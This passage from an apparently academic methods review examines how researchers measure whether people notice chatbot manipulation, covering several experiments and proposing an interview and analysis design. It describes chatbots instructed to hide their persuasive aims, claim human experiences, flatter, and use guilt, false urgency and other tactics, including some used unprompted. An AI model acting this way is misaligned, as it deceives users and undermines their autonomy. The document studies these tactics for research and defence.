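A more direct approach is to show people a message and ask about it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tied ratings of manipulation to one quoted message. Companion chatbots can, for example, appeal to guilt or the fear of missing out. Quoting a message lets the researcher know exactly which words people are judging, but it also draws attention to those words. A high rating shows that people can recognise the manipulation when they look closely, but they may not have looked that closely during a conversation.

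### Whether people who noticed also resisted

The dismissible warnings were the only form of help that significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's recommendations. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price than its rival. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who received these warnings. Yet the warned group did not flag significantly more messages or report more dark patterns afterwards.

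Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. They may be right, but their flags are too insensitive a measure to show it. People may have recognised the problem with the hotel because the dog pointed it out, and chosen the other hotel for that reason, without ever clicking the flag.

The researchers also point to the messages in which the chatbot claimed human experiences. People flagged 14% of these, more than any other kind, but still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with them. These figures don't show whether people who recognised the trick gave in to it, because the flagged messages could all be among the 26.7% whose recommendations people did not follow. To find out, the researchers would need to report how often people followed recommendations in messages they had flagged themselves.

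The share of recommendations followed doesn't measure the effect of the dark patterns. All five groups talked to the same manipulative chatbot, and many people might have accepted its suggestions about restaurants or presentation topics without flattery.

Better evidence comes from experiments that tell only some participants, chosen at random, what the chatbot is doing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to win support for the policy without revealing that goal. A control group saw no label, and a second group saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and also read that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and part of its instructions.

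Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group and 13.1 in the group that saw only the label, but by 6.3 among people who read about the chatbot's intent. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, warnings reduced the average shift towards the chatbot's aim from 15.3 points to 3.3. Warnings about biased writing assistants had failed to protect people, perhaps because they were less specific. Knowing a chatbot's aim can help people resist its influence, although the policy chatbot still persuaded people who had read its instructions.

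Not everyone who saw the disclosure of intent remembered it. Comparing those who did with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who pay more attention may also be harder or easier to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instead compared everyone assigned to the disclosure with everyone assigned to the label alone. In this analysis, the disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.66 points on average. It also raised the share of people who reported seeing a disclosure of intent from 1.4% to 79.1%. If it affected only people who remembered it because they had seen it, the reduction among them was:

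6.66 / (0.791 − 0.014) ≈ 8.6 points

That assumption may be wrong, because a notice can put someone on guard even if they have forgotten it by the end of the survey.

### Asking before and after the truth comes out

In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people chose a topic they might really ask a chatbot about. If they asked about managing their money, for example, the chatbot might push them towards risky decisions. After at least seven messages, they rated the chatbot and its advice, and answered an open question about what they thought the chatbot had been trying to achieve.

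The researchers then revealed the chatbot's hidden aim and said they had instructed it to use manipulative tactics. Participants rated the advice again on the same five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement about the advice | No warnings, before the reveal | No warnings, after | Warnings, before the reveal | Warnings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was biased and pushed me towards one conclusion | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
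| It was accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| It considered several perspectives or options | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| It could help with my situation | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| I plan to act on at least some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

Before the reveal, people who had received warnings rated the advice as 1.25 points more biased than people who hadn't. Afterwards the gap was 0.57, so asking only then would have missed more than half of the difference. It would also have made people who had received no warnings seem almost as alert to bias (5.28) as warned people had been during the conversation (5.55).

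The later answers may be honest and correct. Someone who learns that their financial adviser earns a commission, for example, has good reason to reconsider the advice.

Asking twice shows how ratings change, but the first answer can influence the second. People may stick to their earlier ratings to seem consistent, or lower them because the reveal makes the researchers' expectations obvious. Another group that rated the advice only after the reveal would show whether answering beforehand made a difference.

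The researchers asked about the chatbot's goal only before the reveal. They planned to use the answers for exploratory analysis, and the article doesn't report them. The question would have been more useful earlier in the questionnaire. People first rated whether the chatbot was sincere, ethical and well-intentioned, and whether its advice "pushed me toward one particular conclusion", and these statements could have suggested an answer. Answers from people who received warnings are even harder to interpret, because they could also have learned about the chatbot's hidden incentives from the warnings.

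While developing the warnings, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people, asking the questions in a better order. The interviewer first asked what the chatbot had been trying to achieve, then went back through the transcript with the participant. When they reached a message sent before the first warning, the interviewer asked whether the participant read it differently now than at the time.

One participant described having "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". If the memory is accurate, a questionnaire that asked only about particular tactics would have missed this person's awareness. However, the participant had already seen the warnings, which may have coloured the memory.

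### Remembering a label that never appeared

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people at the end of the survey whether they had seen an AI label or a disclosure of the chatbot's intent before the conversation. The researchers knew what each person had been shown, so they could check the answers.

| What people said they had seen | Among people who saw it | Among people who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | 97.8% (483 of 494) | 29.5% (150 of 509) |
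| Disclosure of intent | 79.1% (393 of 497) | 1.4% of the group that saw only the AI label |

Almost a third of the control group remembered a label that had never appeared. These people probably knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot, since 98% of the control group correctly said so, and they may have assumed from this that there had been a label. People who reported being influenced by a picture may have reasoned similarly when they saw that their rating matched it.

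False memories of a disclosure of intent were much rarer. Chatbots don't usually say they've been told to change your opinion, so people had less reason to assume that this one had. The group behind the 1.4% figure had also seen a real labeled card, which may have made it easier to remember what else had or hadn't been there. People seem more likely to report something falsely if it fits what they already know or expect, so the results don't show that memories of a conversation are generally worthless.

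False reports this common can seriously distort a survey. Suppose half of a chatbot's users say they saw an AI label. If their hit and false-alarm rates were the same as in this experiment, the share who really saw one would be:

(0.50 − 0.295) / (0.978 − 0.295) ≈ 0.30

About a fifth of the people who saw even the disclosure of intent did not report it, although they had to keep it on screen for at least ten seconds and a repeated banner reminded them throughout the conversation that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. If people can forget something this explicit within one survey, they may well forget a brief suspicion of their own.

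The answers also depended on whether the questions mentioned persuasion or manipulation. On scales from 1 to 7, people in the control group averaged about 4.6 on three statements about knowing the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but only about 2.6 on the statement that it had tried to manipulate them. Among people who read the disclosure of intent, the averages were about 5.2 for persuasion and 3.2 for manipulation.

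People can believe without contradiction that a chatbot tried to persuade them but didn't manipulate them. The researchers had told everyone that the chatbot was contacting them for a campaign promoting the policy, and it relied mainly on factual arguments, most of which were accurate. But it had instructions to hide its goal, which some people would consider manipulative. A low rating for manipulation could mean that people missed the concealment or that they didn't think it was serious enough to count as manipulation.

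### What there was to notice

To decide whether someone missed a manipulative message, researchers first have to establish that the message was manipulative. Smith and colleagues had a record of the intended tactics, because their chatbot had to choose any tactic before writing each reply. But when two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It is hard to fault participants for missing tactics that trained readers didn't consistently agree on. The dark patterns in the experiment with the cartoon dog were easier to identify, with a kappa of 0.78.

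*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates the use of manipulative tactics from their effects on people. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive people or invent information. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

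The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and decisions changed. More frequent manipulation did not consistently lead to more successful influence. So someone who says the model tried to make them feel guilty but didn't change their mind may be right.

The studies ended with survey questions about participants' general impressions of the model, their knowledge of AI and their trust in it. The outline of the procedure includes no question about whether participants noticed manipulative tactics. Researchers could add one after the final decisions and compare the answers with the transcripts. For instance, people whose conversations contained an appeal to guilt should report such an appeal more often than other participants. If both groups reported it equally often, their answers would probably reflect a general feeling of being pushed.

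The model might also use manipulative tactics without being told to, so researchers would have to check each transcript before counting a report from the second condition as a false alarm. The control group would be a poor guide to false alarms about a chatbot, because its members never talked to one and their cards were also one-sided.

None of these four experiments included people who talked to a chatbot with no hidden aim or scripted dark patterns. So, as with the 2023 writing assistant, nobody knows how often the same questions would lead people to report manipulation when there was none.

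| Study | Question type | Timing | Comparison group | Known truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Flags on individual messages | During the conversation | People with no briefing or warnings, who used the same chatbot | Script with ten dark patterns, checked in a sample of messages |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Rating of how present dark patterns were | After both tasks | Same as above | Same script, but no clearly correct rating |
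| Smith and colleagues | Open question about the chatbot's goal | After the conversation, before the reveal | People with no warnings, who used the same chatbot | The chatbot's hidden aim |
| Smith and colleagues | Ratings of the advice | Before and after the reveal | Same as above | The hidden aim and the tactic planned for each reply |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Memory of a label or disclosure | End of the survey | People who had not seen it | What appeared on each person's screen |
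| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Ratings of persuasion and manipulation | After the conversation and the final attitude questions | People who saw no disclosure, who used the same chatbot | The chatbot's instructions |
| Akbulut and colleagues | General impressions of the model | After the final decisions | People who read one-sided information cards | The model's instructions and the tactics in each transcript |

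## A funnel interview for conversations with persuasive AI

Researchers can adapt funnel debriefing to conversations with chatbots, but they need to change some of the usual questions. In a priming experiment, everyone in the treated group reads the same words, so researchers can ask them all the same question about those words, whereas a chatbot writes different messages for each person. It may flatter someone once, or it may press the same point gently in ten replies, in which case no single message looks suspicious.

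The chatbot also reacts to the participant. The chatbot that Smith and colleagues used had instructions to back off when someone resisted, so people who argued back may have faced less manipulation. A researcher who compared people who faced many tactics with people who faced few could end up comparing trusting participants with argumentative ones. Comparing groups randomly assigned to different chatbots is safer.

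Participants' expectations are different too. Anyone who has just talked to a chatbot for a study will guess that the study is about AI, and many will guess that it is about whether AI can change people's minds. They could guess this without noticing what this particular chatbot did, so an answer counts as evidence only if it is more specific, for example about which side the chatbot took or how it argued.

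These studies are easier than older ones in one respect, because there is a complete record of the conversation. Researchers can compare what participants report with what they actually saw, and can show them the conversation again.

### The interview, step by step

The researcher records the participant's opinion before the conversation and again straight after it. The awareness questions come after the second rating because they could change it. The participant answers on a screen, one page at a time, and cannot go back to change an answer. If a person conducts the interview aloud, a recording also preserves the original answers, provided the researcher notes the step at which the participant gave each one.

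| Step | Sample wording | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | "What do you think this study was about? What gave you that idea?" | Standard in funnels, but a weak question here because most people will mention AI. |
| 2. Change of view | "Has your view of [the topic] changed since you started the conversation? What makes you think it has, or hasn't?" | Smith and colleagues asked a similar question but did not analyse the answers. Experiments suggest that people often infer such answers. |
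| 3. The assistant's aim | "What do you think the assistant was trying to do?" | Smith and colleagues asked this before revealing the truth, but published no results. |
| 4. Anything odd | "How did the assistant come across? Did anything seem odd, or did it all seem normal?" | Common in funnels. In the face-swapping experiment, similar questions added only one detection. |
| 5. Specific tactics | "Which of these did the assistant do? Some people's assistants did none of them." | Experiments show that people recognise more than they recall. Adding tactics that the assistant did not use is a proposal. |
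| 6. Timing | "When did you first think so: during the conversation, or when you read the list?" | Page asked about timing in 1969, but nobody could check the answers. |
| 7. Rereading | "Here is your conversation. Please mark any message that you think tried to influence you unfairly. Did you think so when you first read it, or only now?" | Smith and colleagues went through transcripts with 12 people. Recording the two kinds of mark separately is a proposal. |
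| 8. After the truth | "Did you notice anything during the conversation that you chose not to mention? Your answer won't affect your payment." | Students whom a confederate had tipped off admitted it more often after hearing the truth. Its use with chatbots is a proposal. |

Tested findings support the order of the questions and the use of recognition after recall. Nobody has tested the interview as a whole.

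The third question matters most, because a chatbot's hidden aim is specific enough for people to get it wrong. Someone who writes "it wanted me to take more risks with my savings" has identified the aim. "It wanted to help me" and "it was trying to persuade me" should both score lower, and differently from each other. The question comes before any mention of bias, pressure or manipulation, so a participant who uses one of those words chose it unprompted.

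### Mixing in tactics that the chatbot did not use

A list of tactics helps people who noticed something but couldn't put it into words, but it also encourages people to say yes to whatever is listed. A participant who disliked the chatbot might tick every item, and would get a perfect score if the chatbot had used every tactic on the list. Including decoys, which are tactics the chatbot did not use, helps reveal this kind of answer.

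The definitions that Akbulut and colleagues wrote for coding transcripts could supply both kinds of item. They cover eight tactics:

- appealing to guilt
- exaggerating a danger
- blaming or disparaging a group of people
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- casting doubt on the person's own judgment or memory
- making false promises
- pressing the person to conform
- creating false urgency

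Participants would see these as plain descriptions, such as "It made you feel you would be letting someone down" or "It said you had to decide soon". The list should avoid the word "manipulation", which would require participants to judge what the AI did as well as remember it.

People tend to "remember" the tactics they expect, just as people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's control group "remembered" an AI label they never saw. Because some tactics sound more likely than others, a fair test uses each tactic on some participants and makes it a decoy for others. The software could pick four of the eight tactics at random for each conversation. Suppose 40 of the 100 people whose chatbot appealed to guilt report that tactic, as do 25 of the 100 people whose chatbot didn't use it. Only the difference of 15 percentage points is evidence that people noticed the appeals to guilt.

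A language model can also use a tactic it wasn't instructed to use, so the researcher has to check each transcript before treating an item as a decoy.

### Rereading the conversation

When participants reread the conversation, they can point to exact messages, which they can't do when answering a questionnaire from memory. But they also reread it with the list of tactics fresh in their minds, so someone who took a compliment at face value may now recognise it as flattery. Because this recognition happened during the interview, the researcher should count it as "see it now" rather than "noticed then".

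*Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) separates the two in a similar way. Participants first judged a co-interviewer's follow-up questions without knowing that a language model had written them. The researchers then revealed this and asked for their thoughts again. The first judgments were already on record, so hindsight could not change them.

"Noticed then" is still a claim about the past, and the choice-blindness experiments showed how easily people can make such claims after learning what to look for. Interviewers can partly check the claim against the transcript. In their interviews, Smith and colleagues stopped at places where a participant's messages had changed and asked what had been happening. A participant's claim to have seen through a message at the time is more believable if their next reply asked for the other side of the argument. It is less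 believable if the reply was enthusiastic, although people sometimes play along.

Participants should mark the messages before they see any label or coder's verdict. In the same interviews, the chatbot's manipulative messages were labelled on screen, and no participant rejected a label outright. Several said the labels matched what they had already sensed. They may have been right, but agreeing with a label is easy and doesn't show that they would have picked out the message themselves.

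The exercise should also include harmless messages. If the conversation is too long to reread in full, the researcher can show all the manipulative messages and an equal number of harmless ones in their original order, with enough context to make sense of them. If people mark 30% of the manipulative messages and 20% of the harmless ones as "noticed then", they have told the two apart only slightly, however confident they sound.

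### Three chatbots to compare

The interview needs at least three groups, because some people will call almost any chatbot manipulative.

In the neutral group, the chatbot discusses the same topic without favouring a side. Reports of manipulation in this group show how many people report it because they distrust chatbots in general or because the questions suggest it.

In the honest-persuasion group, the chatbot tells people it is arguing for one side and uses facts and relevant reasons. This group shows whether people report manipulation whenever a chatbot tries to change their mind. In the covert-steering group, the chatbot hides its aim and uses manipulative tactics.

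The second group is the hardest to design. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as having transparent goals, so a chatbot that gives good arguments but hides its purpose doesn't fully qualify. But announcing the purpose can put people on guard, as it did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The honest and covert groups would then differ both in what people knew beforehand and in how the chatbot argued. A fourth group, in which the chatbot hides its purpose but uses only accurate arguments, would separate the effects of these differences.

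The researcher should also check how far opinions moved in each group. People who see that their view has changed may infer that something manipulated them. If covert steering changes opinions more, it could produce more reports of manipulation even if nobody noticed a tactic.

### Establishing what each conversation contained

A chatbot's instructions show what the researchers intended, but not what the chatbot wrote. In Akbulut and colleagues' public policy conversations, a language model acting as judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was told to use them, and still in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive anyone.

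These percentages have large consequences for whole conversations. If each reply were independent of the others, a conversation with five replies would contain at least one manipulative reply 84% of the time in the first group and 37% of the time in the second:

1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵ ≈ 0.84

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 0.37

Tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, while longer conversations would raise them. Either way, some people in a "manipulative" group encounter no tactics they could notice, and some people in a supposedly cleaner group encounter at least one.

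The researcher can get closer to the truth by having the chatbot record its chosen tactic before it writes each reply, as Smith and colleagues did. At least two people who don't know which group a conversation came from should then read it. In a check of this kind by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, two coders each found a dark pattern in most of the 51 scripted messages, but both found one in only 40. Requiring both coders to find one would therefore discard about a fifth of the messages. It seems best to keep disputed messages in a separate category and report the results with and without them.

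Coders also need to see enough of the conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues showed theirs one user message and the reply to it. That is enough to recognise a chatbot's claim to remember the smell of bread, but not always enough to tell whether the chatbot slipped in a new topic, because the user might have raised it earlier. The two coders correctly identified five and seven of the eight examples of this tactic, but all 12 examples of harmful advice. A tactic that builds up over many replies would be even harder to judge from single messages.

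The main analysis should still compare the groups as the researcher assigned them. The coded transcripts then help to explain the result.

### Measuring how well people tell steering from honest persuasion

Suppose 200 people talk to the covertly steering chatbot and 88 of them (44%) report manipulation. Of another 200 who talk to the honest persuader, 60 (30%) report it. If the coders have confirmed which conversations contained manipulation, the 44% can be read as a hit rate and the 30% as a false-alarm rate.

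Psychologists often combine two such rates into a single measure called d′ ("d prime"). They assume that each person has a stronger or weaker impression of having been manipulated, and reports manipulation if that impression passes a threshold. They also assume that the threshold is the same for both groups and that the strength of the impressions in each group follows a bell curve of the same width. The value of d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If it is 0, the curves are identical.

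To calculate it, the researcher converts each percentage into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it:

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.30) = −0.15 − (−0.52) ≈ 0.37

This difference is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one the chatbot had covertly steered would have the stronger impression of manipulation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

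Unlike a simple subtraction, d′ measures how well people distinguish the two chatbots separately from how readily they report manipulation. If a cautious wording led only 10% of the honest group to report manipulation, the same d′ would predict 18% in the steered group. With a more leading question, the figures might be 50% and 65%. The gap between the groups is 8 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second, although people distinguish the chatbots equally well in both.

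An approximate standard error comes from the formula below, where *p* is the share of each group that reported manipulation, *n* is the number of people in the group, and *φ* is the height of the bell curve at the corresponding z-score:

SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / (*n*₁*φ*₁²) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / (*n*₂*φ*₂²)]

With 200 people per group and heights of 0.394 and 0.348, the standard error is about 0.13, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.63. The groups very probably differ, but the difference could be anywhere from almost negligible to fairly large. With only 50 people per group, the interval would run from −0.13 to 0.88, and we could not conclude that people had told the chatbots apart.

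Published results suggest that small values are realistic. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". In the policy conversations, answers averaged 3.50 out of 5 when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate and 3.70 when it did not. The difference was about 0.16 standard deviations, even though manipulative replies were more than three times as common in the first group. Both chatbots argued for one side, which may explain part of the similarity. A question about particular tactics might have separated the groups better.

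### Letting a language model ask the questions

Interviewing hundreds of people is expensive, so researchers may want a language model to do it. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to typed interviews about getting help with their studies, conducted by either a trained person or a small language model. The interviews took about the same time in both groups, but the model asked more than twice as many questions and got roughly 65% more text from the students. Raters found no difference in how specific the answers were, but the study was too small to rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

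Participants may learn something from every question in a funnel, so adding questions doesn't necessarily improve it. Suppose a participant says the assistant was "a bit much", and the interviewer replies, "What made you feel it was pressuring you?" The participant hadn't mentioned pressure, but now has a reason to because the interviewer brought it up. It would be safer to ask, "What do you mean by 'a bit much'?"

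Researchers who build AI interviewers already check for leading questions. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) uses a language model to count them, defining them as questions that suggest a desired answer, embed an assumption or steer the participant. *SparkMe* (2026) also counts questions that introduce new content or evaluate what the person has said, so even "Good point, did anything else bother you?" would count as leading. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) compares questions from GPT-4o and from human analysts after telling both which common mistake to avoid. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reviews earlier work and finds the evidence on the quality of AI-written follow-up questions inconclusive.

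The safest arrangement is to fix the main questions and let the model write only short follow-ups, using words the participant has already used. Guven and colleagues' system comes close, but it can also reword a main question or skip one that the participant seems to have already answered. Researchers should switch off both features for a funnel, because every participant needs to get the same hints in the same order.

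*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) used an AI interviewer that tailored follow-up questions to each person. One set of participants also answered four fixed questions at the end, a useful control that let the researchers separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of asking more questions. The study had to switch to a different AI model partway through because the provider withdrew the first one. In an awareness study, researchers could mistake the effect of such a switch for a change in how much people noticed. Guven and colleagues avoided that risk by running their model on their own computers. They still had to discard four interviews from the first day, when the model repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview.

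It is unclear whether people are more candid with a machine. In Blackhart and colleagues' study, students revealed slightly more on a computer questionnaire than to an experimenter, but a questionnaire isn't a conversation. Someone who has just met a manipulative chatbot may wonder whether the interviewer is the same system. Guven and colleagues told students who was interviewing them, and acknowledge that this could have affected how much the students disclosed. Only students with the AI interviewer skipped questions. To measure candour directly, researchers could secretly tell some participants the chatbot's aim, randomly assign them to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a plain form, and compare how many in each group admit what they know.

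Another risk in online studies is that participants could paste the conversation into a second chatbot and ask what the assistant had been trying to do. Even an excellent answer would then reflect the second chatbot's analysis rather than the participant's own awareness of manipulation. Guven and colleagues held their interviews on site, which kept students from having AI tools write their answers.

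### Letting a language model code the answers

Language models can also help to code transcripts, but they are much better at clear cases than at doubtful ones. Akbulut and colleagues' model judge correctly classified 94.8% of the examples that experts had labelled as clearly manipulative or clearly not. On a harder set with many borderline cases, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. People also disagreed with each other about the hard cases. In a small sample of them, experts agreed slightly with the model (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and no more than chance with ordinary raters (−0.05).

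Smith and colleagues' two human coders agreed moderately with each other, but a language model's agreement with them was barely above chance, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose the best of nine models, which matched their script on 92% of test messages. Agreement fell to about 80% during the experiment.

All of these models were given chatbot messages. Answers to awareness questions pose a different problem because they are often short and vague. Two people who rated how specific the answers in Guven and colleagues' interviews were gave the same score only 53% of the time, but their scores were within a point of each other 94% of the time. For awareness questions, a few concrete categories would probably work better than a five-point scale: names the hidden aim, names only the side, mentions a general unease, or mentions nothing.

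Two people should code a sample of answers from every group before a model codes the rest. Researchers should check the model's agreement with them within each group, not just overall. If the model codes vague answers as showing awareness more often in the steered group, perhaps because those answers are longer, it will create a false difference between groups. The coder, whether a person or a model, should see the answer without the conversation, since a transcript full of flattery can make "it was very friendly" seem like an expression of suspicion.

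### What a low rate of reports can mean

If few people report manipulation, there may have been none, or the others may have missed it or noticed it and kept quiet. The interview alone can't always distinguish between these explanations, but additional measures can.

| Explanation | Measure to add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| There was no manipulation | Independent coding of the transcripts | Coders find few or no manipulative messages. |
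| People did not notice it | A group that learns about the manipulation beforehand | Most people in this group report it, while uninformed people choose real tactics no more often than decoys. |
| People noticed but did not say so | The same informed group | Many people in this group don't report it either. |

The informed group shows how often people report manipulation when they know about it. In the example above, 44% of the steered group and 30% of the honest group reported manipulation. If 90% of informed people report it, the correction for an imperfect probe suggests that about 23% of the steered group noticed. If only 60% of informed people report it, the estimate rises to about 47%. In both cases d′ is 0.37, because it measures how well the reports distinguish the steered group from the honest group and doesn't measure how many people notice manipulation without reporting it.

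How the informed group learns the secret affects the estimate of how many people noticed. People who hear it openly from the researchers may report it more readily than people who worked it out alone, which would make the hit rate too high and the estimate too low. A tip from a supposed fellow participant may have the opposite effect, as in the planted-knowledge experiments. Using both methods would give a range of estimates.

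An easier check is to include a chatbot whose manipulation is obvious. In Smith and colleagues' interviews, people often recognised without help what the first version of the chatbot was doing, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. If participants report the obvious manipulation but not the subtle one, they probably missed the subtle one. If they report neither, the problem may be the questions or the participants' willingness to answer them.

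Some people will notice the assistant's aim and tactics but not call them manipulation, as may have happened with the policy chatbot. The researcher should count people as aware if their answers about the aim and tactics show that they noticed, even if they answer "no" when asked whether the assistant manipulated them.
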